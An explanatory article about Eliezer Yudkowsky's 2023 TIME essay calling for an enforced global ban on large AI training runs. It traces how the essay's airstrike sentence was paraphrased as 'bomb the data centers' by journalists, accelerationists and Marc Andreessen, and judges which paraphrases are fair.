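# "Bomb the data centers": how a line from a 2023 essay has been used against AI safety

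## What the 2023 Time essay proposed

Critics of AI safety use the phrase "bomb the data centers" to sum up a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Yudkowsky made the proposal in "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", an essay TIME published on March 29, 2023. He called for a worldwide, indefinite ban on training the most powerful AI systems. He also wrote that states should be willing to use airstrikes to destroy a data center that violates the ban.

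The phrase "bomb the data centers" does not appear in the essay. Over the next three years it appeared in manifestos, lobbying, book reviews and arguments about the April 2026 attacks on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Whether those uses were fair depends on the original wording, which is short and fairly precise, and on the argument that leads up to it.

### The author

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to the New Statesman (2025), he set up the organization, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to create a transhuman AI himself. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times profile, describes how he changed his mind. Yudkowsky had left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems and taught himself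 computer science. The longer he worked on a "friendly" AI, the less he believed that anyone could build one. He came to believe that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so a system does not become kinder as it becomes smarter, and that a powerful system with any goal of its own could adopt strategies that harm people.

He has had a good deal of influence on the industry he wants to shut down. In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer. A month before the essay came out, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", a remark the trade publication DatacenterDynamics repeated in its coverage. TIME writes on its *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page that he is widely regarded as a founder of AI alignment, the field of steering AI systems toward the goals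 their designers intend.

The New York Times profile also calls his views extreme "even by the standards of AI pessimists". Both descriptions are accurate, and they explain much of the later quarrel. Critics can present the essay as representative of AI safety because its author helped to found the field, while colleagues can disown it because his views are more extreme than most in the field.

### The letter he would not sign

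The essay replied to an open letter that reached the press the same day. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and a large one uses a great many specialized chips, called GPUs, for weeks or months. The institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter focused on training because most researchers agree that the amount of computation in a run is a good proxy for the power of the resulting system.

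Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The pause never happened, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its newsletter six months later.

The letter and the essay overlap. Like the essay, the letter called for tracking large pools of computing power, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause quickly. The letter did not need a plan for countries that refused to take part, because the institute argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That argument does not apply to an indefinite ban, since a country that stayed outside it would have all the time it needed. The airstrike in the essay was meant to solve this problem.

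Yudkowsky wrote that he respected the signatories and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. He refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He was writing about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. He expected that if anyone built it under the conditions of the time, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and he presented this as the obvious outcome.

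Several steps take him from there to the claim that six months is useless:

- Researchers needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023. Making a superhuman system safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could "very reasonably" take at least half as long.
- Engineers normally learn from failures. Here the first serious failure leaves nobody alive to learn from it, so the work has to succeed on the first critical try.
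- Nobody had a plan that he thought could work. OpenAI intended to have a future AI solve the problem of aligning AI, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all.
- Nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous threshold lies, so a laboratory might cross it without noticing.

He added that many people inside the industry shared his fear but kept working because they assumed that others would go on without them. This is a collective action problem, in which each participant would prefer that everyone stop but none gains by stopping alone. The usual remedy is a rule that binds everyone. He said he would have backed a six-month moratorium if it had been part of any plan for survival.

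### The proposal, step by step

The policy appears late in the essay, after nearly thirty mostly short paragraphs of argument, and takes up only a few paragraphs. Each measure after the first closes a gap left by the previous one.

Yudkowsky begins by calling for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If the United States goes first, he writes, China must be able to see that the United States is not seeking an advantage. He considers one exemption, for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the point where it starts talking or planning. He would drop this exemption if it complicated matters.

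Next, states would shut down all the large GPU clusters, which he describes as "the large computer farms where the most powerful AIs are refined". Because people could still build new clusters, he also proposes a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Governments would have to lower this ceiling over time, because programmers keep finding ways to train AI more efficiently on the same hardware.

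That covers countries that have adopted the rules. He also wants immediate multinational agreements to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad, and he wants states to track every GPU sold so that the work can't continue in secret. He proposes the airstrike for the remaining case, in which a country that never joins the agreements obtains the chips anyway and starts building a data center.

MIRI has since adopted the essay's aim, though not necessarily each of these measures. In its communications strategy for 2024, MIRI said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

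### The airstrike sentence

Yudkowsky begins the sentence with a condition: "If intelligence says that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster". He then says that a breach of the moratorium should frighten the reader more than "a shooting conflict between nations". He names the act last: "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". DatacenterDynamics printed the whole sentence the week the essay was published, and its wording matches the authorized repost except that it spells "data center" as two words.

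Yudkowsky is addressing governments in this sentence, and he gives private individuals nothing to do. The verbs are imperatives with no stated subject, which is one reason the sentence is so easy to quote out of context. But the passage around it also calls for multinational agreements and a register of every chip sold, which only governments can put in place, and the next paragraph refers to "allied nuclear countries".

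The evidence for a violation would be "intelligence," meaning the findings of spy agencies. Yudkowsky does not say how certain the agencies must be. He also doesn't say how large a cluster must be to count, though the preceding sentences make clear that he means large ones. Critics who point out these gaps are reading the proposal correctly.

The proposed strike would target only the offending data center, in a country outside the agreement. A member country would close such a data center within its borders under its own law.

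In the essay's sentence about airstrikes, a strike comes only after the ban is in place. No such agreement was in force in March 2023, so under the sentence's terms no data center that existed then qualified as a target. Once a ban is in force, a strike could come while a country "is building" the cluster, before a training run begins or a dangerous system exists. The strike would therefore be preemptive, the word Yudkowsky himself used for it two days later.

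Yudkowsky names an airstrike, an ordinary act of war by one state on the territory of another. "Be willing to" expresses readiness to strike, and if the threat worked, no strike would take place. He doesn't mention diplomatic warnings or sanctions as earlier steps, although in an addendum the next day he listed sanctions and war among the possible downsides of any effective treaty.

The word "rogue" usually suggests someone who has broken a rule they were under, but a government that never signed the agreement has broken no promise. Yudkowsky nonetheless writes of the moratorium "being violated" by such a country, so he treats the ban as binding on every country, whether or not it signed. This goes beyond ordinary treaty enforcement. Most arms-control agreements bind only the states that join them, and a state that stays out may face pressure but does not usually risk being bombed for refusing.

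In an addendum to the TIME essay dated March 31, he agreed with critics who had raised this point and called an alliance that declares its intent to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. The raid resembles his case in that one state destroyed another's facility before it could operate, but it is a weaker precedent for striking non-signatories, because Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not.

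He went this far because he believed that a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone. If so, a ban with even one determined holdout protects nobody, and a treaty that waits for every signature lets any government block a measure the others need to survive. The sentence reads very differently when quoted without that premise. A reader who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred, or who thinks a cluster outside the ban would most likely produce another chatbot, has no reason to accept his conclusion.

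In the next paragraph, Yudkowsky applies the same ranking of dangers to nuclear war. He writes that states should say explicitly in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He adds that allied nuclear countries should accept some risk of such an exchange if that is what it takes to reduce the risk from large training runs. He soon had to clarify that he was not calling for first use, meaning using nuclear weapons before an opponent does.

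Yudkowsky did not think this policy was likely. He wrote in the essay that if it came about, he and his partner would hold each other and say that a miracle had happened. In the March 31 addendum, he called the policy a last resort and said he did not expect governments to adopt it.

### The camps

Everyone who reads a sentence like this one already has some view of AI, and most of the people who later quoted it belonged to groups that already existed.

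People in the field of AI safety disagree about policy. Some want audits and reporting rules, others want a pause, and a few want the kind of ban that Yudkowsky described. The open letter and his refusal to sign it illustrate this range. Many of them believe that AI poses an existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's future. Opponents call people who think advanced AI may well kill everyone "doomers", a word that had become a pejorative in Washington by 2025, according to the profile in DT Next.

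Accelerationists think people should develop AI as fast as possible. Their best-known branch is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared in July 2022 in the newsletter of a pseudonymous writer, Beff. It argues that markets are better than top-down control at finding uses for a new technology, and it closes with a list of points against "AGI alarmists" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything a human mind can). It predates the Time essay by eight months, so the dispute was already under way when the essay's airstrike sentence gave accelerationists something to quote.

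Techno-optimists believe that technology, left largely free, is the main source of human welfare. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls himself one, published a manifesto in October 2023 that said "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023). In his view, a moratorium kills people even if nobody enforces it, because it holds back AI that would have saved them.

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements aim, in different combinations, to remake humanity through technology, reason more carefully, do the most good and protect the very distant future. Torres and Gebru make a different criticism from the others, arguing that the seven form one connected ideology whose adherents use the threat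 of extinction to justify costly or harmful projects. Yudkowsky has ties to several of these movements. As a young man he spent his time online with the Extropians, a circle of futurists, and was captivated by the singularity, the hypothetical moment when AI surpasses human intelligence. He later became the leading thinker of the rationalist movement.

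## How "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter" became "bomb the data centers"

In Yudkowsky's sentence, states would use an ordinary airstrike to enforce a ban already in place, and would hit only the site that broke it. By April 4, 2023, six days after the essay appeared in TIME, writers had changed the attacker, the reason, the target, and the weapon. Several changed the wording in the headline but quoted the sentence correctly a few paragraphs down.

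### The early headlines

DatacenterDynamics stayed closest to the original. Its headline quoted the airstrike sentence, and the article printed the surrounding passage. The article opened with a looser paraphrase, that Yudkowsky believes "we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centers". The words "prepared to" and "rogue" keep some of his meaning, but "we" replaces the states and could mean a government, humanity or the readers. This did little harm, since anyone who read on would see that he was writing about a country outside the agreement violating the moratorium.

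AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* uses the verb "bomb" in its opening line, "We may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity". It later lists the multinational agreements and mentions airstrikes "if necessary", but it never connects the agreements to the word "rogue", so a reader can't tell what would make a data center rogue. The article also gives a reason for the strike that Yudkowsky did not. It says data centers work as the brain of an AI, so destroying the AI would mean destroying the buildings that power it, but by Yudkowsky's argument a strike on a finished superintelligence would come too late.

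The web address of the article on the technology news site Futurism contains the words "ai expert bomb datacenters" and leaves out both the ban and the word "rogue". The article's text is more careful. It keeps the condition, saying that violators of "future anti-AI sanctions" would face severe consequences, and it quotes the words of the airstrike sentence accurately. But it splits that sentence at the semicolon and capitalizes the last clause, so "Be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" becomes a separate command. Futurism also summarizes the whole proposal, in its own words, as shutting AI down "by any means necessary".

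The exact shorthand was in print by April 4. In *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, written for his newsletter Pirate Wires, Mike Solana described an "AI doomer suggestion we start bombing data centers". He summarized the essay in a numbered list, and one item shows how the shorthand could grow out of the original. Yudkowsky had called for shutting down all the large GPU clusters and explained in parentheses what those were. Solana kept the call but replaced the explanation with "whatever it takes here". Like Futurism's "any means necessary", this wording introduces force earlier than the essay does. The essay mentions an airstrike only for a country outside the agreement, while in Solana's list force could begin with the shutdown itself.

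Solana did quote the clause about the rogue datacenter, and then repeated "ROGUE DATACENTER" in capitals. He evidently thought the adjective made the idea sound worse, but he left "rogue" out of his title.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* changed the weapon.

| What changed | In the essay, March 29, 2023 | In the later version | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|
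| Actor | Governments that have agreed on a ban | "we should be prepared to blow up" | DatacenterDynamics, the same week |
| Condition | A country outside the agreement builds a cluster while the ban is in force | "we start bombing" | Solana, April 4, 2023 |
| Target | "a rogue datacenter" | "the Data Centers" | Solana, title, April 4, 2023 |
| Weapon | "by airstrike" | "threaten to nuke countries" | Vice, spring 2023 |

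### What each change does

The most damaging change is leaving out who would do the bombing, because that determines what kind of act people picture. A state that bombs a building abroad commits an act of war, while a private citizen who bombs one at home commits a crime, and probably terrorism. In *AI doomers will doom us*, the script of a video commentary, Vivek Haldar wrote that AI doomers "want to start blowing up stuff". This wording makes the doomers themselves the bombers, and turns one man's advice to governments into the wish of a whole camp. Haldar went on to mention Yudkowsky and airstrikes, which private citizens can't carry out, so a patient viewer could work out that the opening was an exaggeration. The essay made the actor easier to leave out than it had to be, because its commands don't say who should carry them out.

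Dropping the condition turns a threat against some future violator into a plan for the present. Solana does this with the word "start", since there was not yet a ban to enforce. A reader's comment in the newsletter Human Progress is milder, saying Yudkowsky proposed that "nations should be willing to bomb datacenters". That wording keeps the actor and the willingness but omits the treaty, which the bombing would be meant to enforce. Readers friendly to AI safety noticed the problem early. One of them criticized the essay on a discussion forum for contemplating force against nuclear powers, then edited the comment after another replied that Yudkowsky wanted governments to adopt a policy that might lead to a strike in certain circumstances, not to carry out any particular strike at the time.

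The target grew in two ways. Haldar wrote of "airstriking datacenters that could possibly be training an AGI", which replaces a breach of an agreement with a mere possibility and could cover many commercial sites. Solana's numbered list has states ready to "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters", which makes the target a country rather than a building. The essay's wording is partly responsible, because only a few lines separate "Shut down all the large GPU clusters" from the mention of an airstrike, and somebody reading fast could easily merge the two into a proposal to bomb all the clusters.

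### The nuclear version

The essay has two clauses on nuclear war, and neither specifies who would fire first. One describes nuclear war as a lesser evil than extinction by AI, and the other calls for allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange".

Vice illustrated its article with the fireball of the 1945 Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. Its headline, "Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI", is closer to the essay than the article is. The headline follows if preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a nuclear war and if, as Yudkowsky holds, such an AI means extinction. But the article also says he asked governments to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology", which he did not. Vice quoted both the airstrike sentence and the nuclear clauses in full, so a reader could check. The article shows some signs of haste, such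 as turning his ceiling on computing power into a ceiling on "power draw", which refers to electricity.

Vice also made a serious argument that an airstrike by the United States or China on the other would start a war, since these are the countries racing to build AI and both have nuclear weapons. The United States had recently shot down a Chinese balloon, and Vice doubted it would respond more mildly to the bombing of a data center in San Antonio. Yudkowsky did not want things to go this way, and his plan assumes that both countries have joined the ban. But if one of them stayed out and built a large cluster, his sentence would call for the strike Vice describes.

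Twitter users had the same disagreement in Community Notes, where users propose corrections to posts and a correction appears publicly only if enough raters find it helpful. Birdwatch Archive (2023), a record of these proposals, includes a note from April 2, 2023, about a tweet posted the day before. The note said that the essay calls for international treaties but "does not call for nuclear strikes". It never received enough ratings to appear. Birdwatch Archive also includes a counter-note that another user filed fourteen hours after the first. This user conceded that the essay said "airstrike" and not "nuke", but argued that the tweet needed no correction because most countries capable of such computing are nuclear powers and an attack on one would probably provoke a nuclear war.

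The counter-note conflates risking a nuclear attack with launching one. The distinction matters for judging what Yudkowsky proposed, because a government that bombs a building with conventional weapons leaves the next decision to its opponent, who may decide not to respond with nuclear weapons. Someone who cares only about the number of dead can fairly call the distinction minor, since that number might be the same either way.

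Yudkowsky made this distinction himself in his addendum of March 31. He explained that a strike should go ahead even if the country building the data center has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in response. The "risk of nuclear exchange" was the risk that the country would carry out that threat. He saw no reason to give up the taboo on nuclear first use, and added that he would have said so if he had meant first use, because vagueness on such a subject is dangerous.

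That last remark rests on an argument about deterrence, which he illustrated with Russia. Suppose that the United States, Britain and China have come to believe that a large training run could kill everyone, and that Russia starts building a large cluster. They will bomb it even if they are certain that Russia would answer with nuclear weapons, since they think the alternative is worse. Now suppose Russia doesn't know this and expects a nuclear threat to make them back down. Russia keeps building, the allies strike, and they end up in a war that neither side wanted. An explicit warning in advance removes the misunderstanding. As Yudkowsky pointed out, the argument holds even if the allies are wrong about AI, because it depends only on what they believe and how they will act. It explains why he included the nuclear clauses in a magazine essay.

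Yudkowsky blamed the misreading on suggestion, writing that people who are told a text contains something will see it there. This is too generous to his own prose. A forum member who reposted his clarification disagreed with him, because some people there had apparently formed the impression that he meant nuclear strikes without any prompting, probably by reading quickly. One commenter wrote of his "calls for nuclear strikes on AI centers", then reread the essay and withdrew the claim. Another could at first find no interpretation except a threat to bomb nuclear-armed countries. On a second look, he decided that Yudkowsky more likely meant conventional bombs, but he still objected because bombing Russia or China carries a high chance of nuclear war even if the bombs are conventional. These readers were inclined to give Yudkowsky a hearing and still needed a second reading, so a hostile reader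 was unlikely to understand him on the first.

### The podcast remark

The nuclear version has a better source than the essay, although the early articles did not use it. In February 2023, about five weeks before the essay, Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. One of the hosts, Ryan Sean Adams, asked why countries could not simply agree to be careful with AI, as they had with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky thought AI was much harder, and compared it to a world in which a billion pounds of laundry detergent in one place would end all life, smaller piles produced gold, and nobody could calculate the deadly amount.

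He then asked what success would even look like, and how the world would get to a treaty under which the United States and China "would both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if Russia built too large a GPU cluster. The other host, David Hoffman, replied that this sounded like a topic of despair.

The remark plainly describes nuclear first use. Yudkowsky was speaking off the cuff and asking how anyone could reach an outcome he considered nearly out of reach, which softens it somewhat. But he introduced the scene as a picture of "the winning world", so a listener who concluded that he would welcome such a treaty understood him correctly.

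Yudkowsky retracted the podcast remark on Twitter on April 1, 2023, three days after the essay came out, while people were arguing about its nuclear clauses. Few people seem to have noticed the retraction. Three years later he published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay prompted by the April 2026 attack on Altman's home, in which he called "nuking datacenters" a fabricated quotation. A reader quoted the Bankless passage in the comments and concluded that Yudkowsky had indeed proposed using nuclear weapons against a GPU cluster. After another commenter objected, the reader added a link to the retraction and admitted not having known about it. A third participant argued that even the podcast remark was about being willing to use nuclear weapons, not about using them. That reading is hard to reconcile with the remark, which describes the two countries signing a treaty to use them.

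Yudkowsky is right that "nuking datacenters" doesn't appear in his essay, but he wrongly implies that critics made the idea up from nothing. He could have prevented the exchange by mentioning the podcast himself.

His 2026 essay contains his clearest account of the policy. It uses the example of North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he writes, diplomats should first tell it, sincerely, that it was terrifying the United States and China and must shut the site down. If that failed, "a conventional missile will do quite well". He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, since it would not survive the consequences, but he thinks the strike should go ahead despite the risk. The 2023 essay did not include the diplomatic warning, and would have been somewhat harder to caricature if it had.

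### "Two words I did not utter"

Yudkowsky was already complaining about this kind of summary seven weeks before the essay was published. On February 10, 2023, he wrote on Twitter that there seemed to be a campaign to fake the story that AI alignment theorists advocate violence. When people answered that he favored laws, and that laws rest on force, he drew the distinction he accuses critics of erasing, explaining that by violence he meant individuals initiating force. He wanted police to exist, would accept military action against laboratories working on superpathogens, and would back a treaty against large training runs with all his heart.

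*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* makes the complaint more sharply. Yudkowsky writes that opponents are lying when they misquote him as calling for "b*mbing datacenters" (the asterisk is his), "two words I did not utter". TIME had given him one day to write the piece so that it would still be topical, but he believed he had phrased this part carefully. He thought that even out of context, the words about a rogue datacenter and an airstrike made it clear that he meant states defending a ban that had been working, not "some guy with a truck bomb" who attacks one site in his own country while all the others keep running. He accuses some accelerationists of this lie and says explicitly that he does not mean all of them. He reports that when they are challenged, they reply that there is no important difference, and he answers that if the difference is worth lying about, it must be important.

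He cares about more than being quoted correctly, because a summary that leaves out the state attributes to him an act he considers both wrong and useless. In his account, force under a law comes from a few known sources and follows rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it by obeying, which they can't do with freelance violence. Ideally, an international ban backed by a credible threat would never require a strike, because every government would know what triggered one and avoid it. He also thinks a lone bomber would achieve nothing, since the companies would buy their chips and carry on elsewhere.

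This argument is persuasive on its main point but overstates the misquotation. DatacenterDynamics, AI Magazine, Vice and Solana paraphrased Yudkowsky, as headlines do, and did not put "bomb the data centers" in quotation marks as his words. Anyone who did print the phrase as a quotation got it wrong, and Yudkowsky may have such people in mind. But most of the trouble comes from paraphrase, which should be judged by whether it leaves people with a true belief.

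### The case that the shorthand is fair

An airstrike on a building is a bombing, and Yudkowsky is badly placed to object to the blunter verb "bomb". In his first addendum, on March 30, 2023, he praised George Orwell for attacking the euphemisms that hide dead bodies behind official prose, and in 2026 he defended the airstrike sentence by saying that such a policy should not be "dressed up" in obscuring language. His defenders used "bomb" too. In a long defense published soon after the essay, a sympathetic blogger wrote, apparently without drawing objections to the word, that the point of being willing to bomb a data center is to prevent its construction, just as guards carry guns so that nobody tries to rob the bank.

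Pointing to the words "be willing to" doesn't defend him either. He wrote in that first addendum that he considers threatening force and then not having to use it not very different morally from using it. Someone who takes him at his word can drop "be willing to" and say that he called for bombing datacenters.

Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful and unlawful force fits police and taxes, where the person facing the force lives under the law, better than it fits a strike on a country that never signed the treaty. To that country's government, the strike would look like a foreign attack over a datacenter. In a 2023 forum exchange, one reader worried that people would hear "unilaterally bomb data centers" when Yudkowsky meant a coalition enforcing a treaty, much as countries treat nuclear and biological weapons. Another replied that countries rarely start wars even over violations of arms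 treaties, and that the proposal was a breach of sovereignty almost without precedent. This commenter argued that calls for preemptive war deserve far more alarm than calls for an ordinary federal law.

The critic in that exchange was not an accelerationist, and put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century above 10 percent but the risk from any single AI system trained in the next five years below 1 percent. Someone with those estimates can fear AI a good deal and still think that bombing a particular cluster would do far more harm than good. Others answered that governments had long considered airstrikes on nuclear enrichment plants an option, for dangers they thought much smaller than extinction. Both sides understood the essay but disagreed about whether "bomb" was a slander or a fair warning.

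Another sympathetic reader went further. This commenter could not understand people who stop recognizing violence once an authority carries it out, since the person shot is just as dead. The commenter wrote that anyone who wants a treaty that works supports violent enforcement when diplomacy fails. They admired Yudkowsky for speaking bluntly, but they did not support bombing data centers and had declined to sign the open letter or anything like it for that reason.

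Short summaries leave out conditions. When a newspaper reports that a senator wants to jail tax cheats, it leaves out the audit, the trial and the appeal, and nobody calls the report a fabrication. By this standard, "bomb the data centers" isn't a fabrication either. It names the most surprising and dangerous part of the plan, which is also the part a voter would most want to know about. The ban depends on that part too, since the airstrike is the means of dealing with holdouts.

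Most of this holds up, but the argument from brevity is the weak part. The tax example works only because readers already know how people end up in jail, so they supply the trial themselves. Almost nobody knows how data centers would come to be bombed, so readers can't supply the treaty, the intelligence report and the holdout country, and they may well imagine a man with explosives instead. Keeping the missing parts takes only a few words. Yudkowsky's own short version in 2026 was "the allies might have to airstrike a datacenter if diplomacy failed", and even "bomb data centers that defy a global AI ban" would fit in a headline.

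### Which versions hold up

The word "bomb" should not be in dispute. "States should be willing to bomb a data center that violates an international AI ban" is a fair paraphrase, and a critic can fairly add that the data center might be in a country that never agreed to the ban and might have nuclear weapons. DatacenterDynamics' wording is clearly fair. AI Magazine's opening line is fair by a narrower margin, because "rogue" at least hints that somebody has broken a rule. Vice's headline is harsh, but someone who knows Yudkowsky's premise can defend it.

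The phrase "bomb the data centers" misleads by omission, and how badly depends on its context. Solana's title appears above a quotation of the actual clause, so readers can correct the impression. The same words alone in a post or speech leave people to guess who would do the bombing, when and why. The comment in Human Progress names the right actor but omits the ban. Each word in these versions has a basis in the essay, so they aren't lies, but someone who hears only them will probably believe something untrue about what Yudkowsky proposed.

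Other versions are outright false. He did not suggest that anyone "start" bombing in 2023, he did not ask private citizens to blow anything up, and the essay does not propose nuclear strikes or threats of them. Quoting him as saying "bomb the data centers" is also inaccurate, even if the gist is fair. A critic can accurately connect him with nuclear first use, but only by citing the Bankless interview instead of TIME and mentioning that he took the remark back.

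## Use by techno-optimists and accelerationists

Marc Andreessen cofounded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and lobbies on AI policy. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), his long reply to AI pessimists, appeared on June 6, 2023, ten weeks after the TIME essay. It brings up airstrikes on data centers twice, first to argue that people who fear extinction by AI are calling for violence and then to argue that they belong to a cult.

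Andreessen had lawmakers in mind. Later that month he told the technology writer Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and that he felt he had to answer people who were demanding laws while in that state.

### From airstrikes to a cult

Andreessen sorts the people who want AI regulated into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", terms he borrows from economists' accounts of Prohibition. Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers got rich because it was illegal. In the AI debate, he applies the first term to people who truly believe that AI poses an existential risk, and the second to executives who would profit from rules that keep out competitors. He suspects that some apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, because universities, think tanks or activist groups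 pay them to attack AI.

He then dismisses the risk itself, writing that AI is math and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He says "true believers" in killer AI want extreme restrictions, from a ban on development "all the way up to military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". In his telling, they argue that because nobody can rule out a catastrophe, everyone must accept precautions that may require "large amounts of physical violence and death".

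He objects that nobody could test such a belief, since the believers don't say what would prove them wrong or how anyone would recognize the danger zone. He also questions their motives, which he says he normally would not do, because he considers their position unscientific and it "is already calling for physical violence". He argues that researchers who build AI while warning about it are boasting about the importance of their work, as John von Neumann thought Robert Oppenheimer was doing when he agonized over the atomic bomb. He says that professional safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that the movement has become a cult. California has produced thousands of cults, he writes, including the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family, and the dangerous ones have trouble avoiding violence and death.

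Andreessen brings up the airstrikes again as evidence of what he calls a cult. He copies Wikipedia's description of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is coming, and adds AI terms in brackets. Next to the claim that only dramatic events can change the world, he inserts "AI bans, airstrikes on datacenters, nuclear strikes on unregulated AI".

The first of these passages is a paraphrase, and the word "military" makes it more accurate than some of the early headlines because it shows that armed forces would carry out the strike. But Andreessen leaves out the treaty and turns a risk of nuclear war into nuclear war. He also presents Yudkowsky as willing to risk war because a catastrophe can't be ruled out, when Yudkowsky thought superintelligence would obviously cause one. This makes Yudkowsky's position easier to dismiss, since almost anyone would reject a war over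 a danger that is merely conceivable.

The bracketed version, which includes "nuclear strikes", summarizes the TIME essay incorrectly. Andreessen may have been thinking of Yudkowsky's remark in the Bankless interview, but Yudkowsky had retracted it two months earlier.

The people committing the violence also change. At first a military bombs a building. A few lines later the believers are calling for "physical violence", and soon afterward the comparison is with the Manson Family, who murdered people in their homes. A reader can go from picturing governments enforcing an agreement to picturing murderous fanatics, though Andreessen never claims that the two are the same.

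The description of millenarianism fits badly. It includes a devout group that survives the upheaval, but Yudkowsky had written on March 31 that he expected everyone to die. Andreessen also has to use "AI bans" twice, as both the dramatic event and the purified world that follows it. A little earlier, he links to better evidence, a personal account of life in and around MIRI. Whether that circle behaved like a cult depends on how its members treated one another, and a treaty proposal is weak evidence of that.

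### One man's proposal, a movement's position

Andreessen added links to many of his words, and the linked pages show how much support each claim had. The airstrike phrase links to the TIME essay, which contains the original sentence. "Nuclear war" links to a hostile post on the economics blog Mish Talk, but even that post kept the word "risk" in its web address, which contains the words "lunatics are willing to risk a global nuclear war".

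The order of the links suggests that "a ban on AI development" links to a New York Times report of March 29, 2023, on the Future of Life Institute's open letter. That letter called for a pause, not a ban, so Andreessen also overstated the mildest proposal in his range. The same paragraph links to an article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak about the dangers of AI but had not called for airstrikes.

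Andreessen turns one author's proposal into a group's position within two paragraphs. He first describes a varied set of people, some of whom have studied the subject for decades and some of whom helped invent the technology. He then writes that "these actors" want restrictions that range from a ban to nuclear war, which is defensible if at least one of them holds each extreme view. But in the next paragraph he refers to "their position", in the singular, and says it calls for violence. This makes Hinton and the signatories of the open letter seem to share a view for which Andreessen's links cite only one author, Yudkowsky, who had not signed the letter.

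The literary scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out this step in margin notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay. He wrote that Yudkowsky is "scarcely a typical critic of AI" and "about as out-there as you can get", yet Andreessen later treats such extremity as characteristic of the critics' position. Jacobs had no stake in defending Yudkowsky, since he sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone. He also complained that Andreessen had promised to consider that question on its merits and "just called names". This is a little unfair, because Andreessen does argue, briefly, that machines lack goals since they never evolved.

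There is some case for holding other people responsible for what Yudkowsky wrote, since he helped to found the field and a major magazine printed his proposal. The Human Progress reader quoted earlier thought the proposal should have ended his career, but that it was instead "largely absorbed into respectable discourse". Much like Andreessen, the reader then moved from the proposal to "the AI extinction movement" and asked whether the movement's real aim was status and funding.

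Haldar also attributes a philosophy, longtermism, to the movement. He traces the essay's talk of airstrikes to it and to an estimate in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that 10^58 minds could one day exist. He argues that a billion deaths today look negligible next to that number. The TIME essay's argument doesn't depend on those future minds, because if everybody on Earth is about to die, the people already alive are reason enough to act.

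Some people close to the AI safety field also objected to the proposal. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety advocates write, a user named Perkins protested that Yudkowsky was calling for "literal nuclear strikes" to stop a threat that "isn't even provably real", and that most AI researchers did not share his views. Perkins was wrong that Yudkowsky had called for nuclear strikes.

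The proposal for airstrikes is also poor evidence of greed. A worldwide ban enforced by bombing wouldn't help an executive who wants to shut out competitors, because the executive's own company would have to stop building too. A researcher who lives on grants would do better with a proposal that donors can defend in public. Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen himself grows richer if AI succeeds, yet never examines his own motives.

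### The burden of proof

The name-calling accompanies a serious argument that does not depend on AI safety being a cult. Suppose a government is deciding whether to bomb a data center in a country with nuclear weapons. It knows fairly well that people inside the building will die and that the other country may retaliate. The strike has a benefit only if several claims about future machines are all true: that somebody could build a superintelligence with that cluster, that the system would have goals of its own, that those goals would lead it to kill people, and that nobody could stop it.

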